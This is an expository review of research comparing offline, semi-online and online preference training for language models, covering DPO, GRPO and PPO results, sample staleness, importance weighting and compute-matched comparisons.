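In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues compared offline DPO, online DPO and several schedules in between. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and every $s$ training steps they updated the copy of the policy that generates responses. Training is fully online when $s$ is 1, and offline when the generating copy stays at the starting model. They call anything in between semi-online.

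They also included GRPO, which samples a group of $n$ responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

If a correct answer to a maths problem gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

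The experiments covered two kinds of task. For maths problems, a program checked the final answer. For open-ended user requests, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses. GPT-4o judged the two open-ended benchmarks in this table:

| Training | $s$ | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
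| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On maths, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On open-ended tasks, the results varied with the benchmark and the judge. Semi-online DPO with $s = 10$ gained 93% of online DPO's advantage over offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but only 39% on Arena-Hard. When an older version of GPT-4 judged Arena-Hard, the gap between $s = 10$ and fully online training shrank from 7.4 points to 0.7. With $s = 5$, semi-online and online DPO were about level on Arena-Hard under both judges. Training with $s = 100$ was too unstable on these tasks with the settings the researchers used.

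GRPO and online DPO performed similarly overall. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored 3.9 points higher with GPT-4o as the judge, while online DPO scored 5.1 points higher with the older judge. When both methods used fresh responses, the choice between a reinforcement learning loss and the DPO loss mattered much less than the move from offline to online training. DPO also learned as well from two responses per prompt as GRPO did from the whole group. On maths, pairing every correct response with every wrong one did not improve DPO further.

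The open-ended experiment isolates freshness unusually well. The starting model generated the responses for the offline arm, and all the DPO arms used the same fixed reference model. The same reward model labeled the responses in every arm, so better labels can't explain the 23.4-point gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

More varied responses could still explain some of the gap between the online and offline arms. Training ran for 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, or about 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. If the offline arm prepared its responses only once, it saw the same pairs in every pass, while the online arm received new ones. An arm that kept sampling new responses from the starting model would show how much of the gap came from repetition.

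On maths, the semi-online and online arms also updated the reference model together with the generating copy, while the offline arm kept it fixed. Part of the gain from offline to semi-online could therefore come from this looser constraint rather than from fresher samples. With a fixed reference, online DPO sometimes collapsed into very short responses, and its reward fell.

When $s$ is 1 in the maths experiment, the reference model is always the current policy, so nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to the SFT model. Online DPO still outperformed offline DPO, so its lead here can't depend on staying closer to the SFT model. Training without that regularisation may be safe only because a program checks the answers, which leaves the policy few grading mistakes to exploit.

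### What occasional refreshing can explain

If semi-online training performs nearly as well as online training, the policy does not need feedback on its latest responses. Its mistakes must last long enough for feedback from 10 or even 100 updates ago to be useful. This rules out the strictest version of the fresh-response explanation for DPO, but not for PPO, which lost performance with much shorter delays in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments.

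The other explanations do not require constantly refreshed responses. Sampling a new set every few dozen updates can widen coverage and keep DPO's implicit penalty focused on text that the policy still generates. The hypothesis that judging is easier than writing requires even less refreshing, since Swamy and colleagues found an online advantage with a single round of sampling. The success of semi-online training therefore weakens the explanation that requires constant refreshing, but does not favour any one of the others.

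The number of updates is also an imperfect measure of a sample's age, because some policies change faster than others. Results from different set-ups therefore don't establish a general limit on that age.

PPO and similar methods normally correct for changes in the policy by giving each response an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that with very old responses a few of these weights become so large that they dominate the update. The effective sample size measures the problem:

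$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

64 responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 64. If one weight rises to 50 while the others stay at 1, the effective sample size falls to about 5. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size drops, and use a baseline that reduces the noise. With these changes, training remained stable even when the responses were 128 steps old.

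Recent work also suggests that the need for fresh responses depends on the algorithm. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a simple method that learns from older responses equalled or beat GRPO on competition maths and programming. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* reports that reusing stored responses can greatly reduce compute while maintaining accuracy.

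However, experiments in which a program checks the answers don't support conclusions about learned reward models, which can become less accurate as the policy changes. Old responses are closer to the data such a model was trained on, which might give them an advantage that maths experiments can't reveal.

### Comparisons at equal compute

No published experiment on text appears to compare DPO with PPO at equal total compute, including the compute used to train the reward model. The explanation that PPO wins by using more compute therefore has not been tested directly.

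The closest match in compute comes from image generation. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) gave DPO 2.99 hours and GRPO 2.92 hours on eight GPUs, counting generation, scoring and policy training but not reward model training. The gap widened at the largest sample-count setting, where DPO took 7.66 hours and GRPO took 8.64.

Compute tables for text models often have the same gap. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports 2.0 GPU-hours for DPO and 6.5 for REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method, but has no entry for training a reward model. The paper's own method trains the policy offline in 0.6 hours, but generating and scoring the data takes another 13.2. An offline arm can therefore use more compute than an online one if its dataset has to be produced first.

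*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) matched a narrower budget by giving online and offline DPO the same number of calls to a scoring program when training a model to predict protein structures. With 100 calls, the two performed about equally. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity score of 0.708 out of 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. This is only indirect evidence about preference training because the experiment used an exact scorer and a protein task.

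*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared methods by the number of preference labels. Its online algorithm, which updates both the reward model and the policy as labels arrive, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match an offline version of reinforcement learning from human feedback with 200,000. But the online algorithm also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and selects informative comparisons, so freshness alone doesn't explain the tenfold reduction. Because the offline version also has a reward model, the experiment tests when to collect labels rather than how PPO compares with DPO.

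Even a comparison between two online methods can depend on how the budget is measured. In *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026), POPO and DAPO both learned much faster per training step than the other baselines. But POPO reached results comparable to DAPO's with about 30% as many generated responses, because DAPO generates many responses that it does not train on.

Fully matching compute between DPO and PPO would also require deciding how DPO should use the extra compute. Offline DPO deteriorated with longer training in experiments by Guo et al. and Xu et al., so more passes over the same pairs are unlikely to close the gap on their own. The extra compute could instead be used for a wider search of settings or a larger policy. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of training algorithms changed between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters,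 so a compute-matched result at one size might not hold at another.
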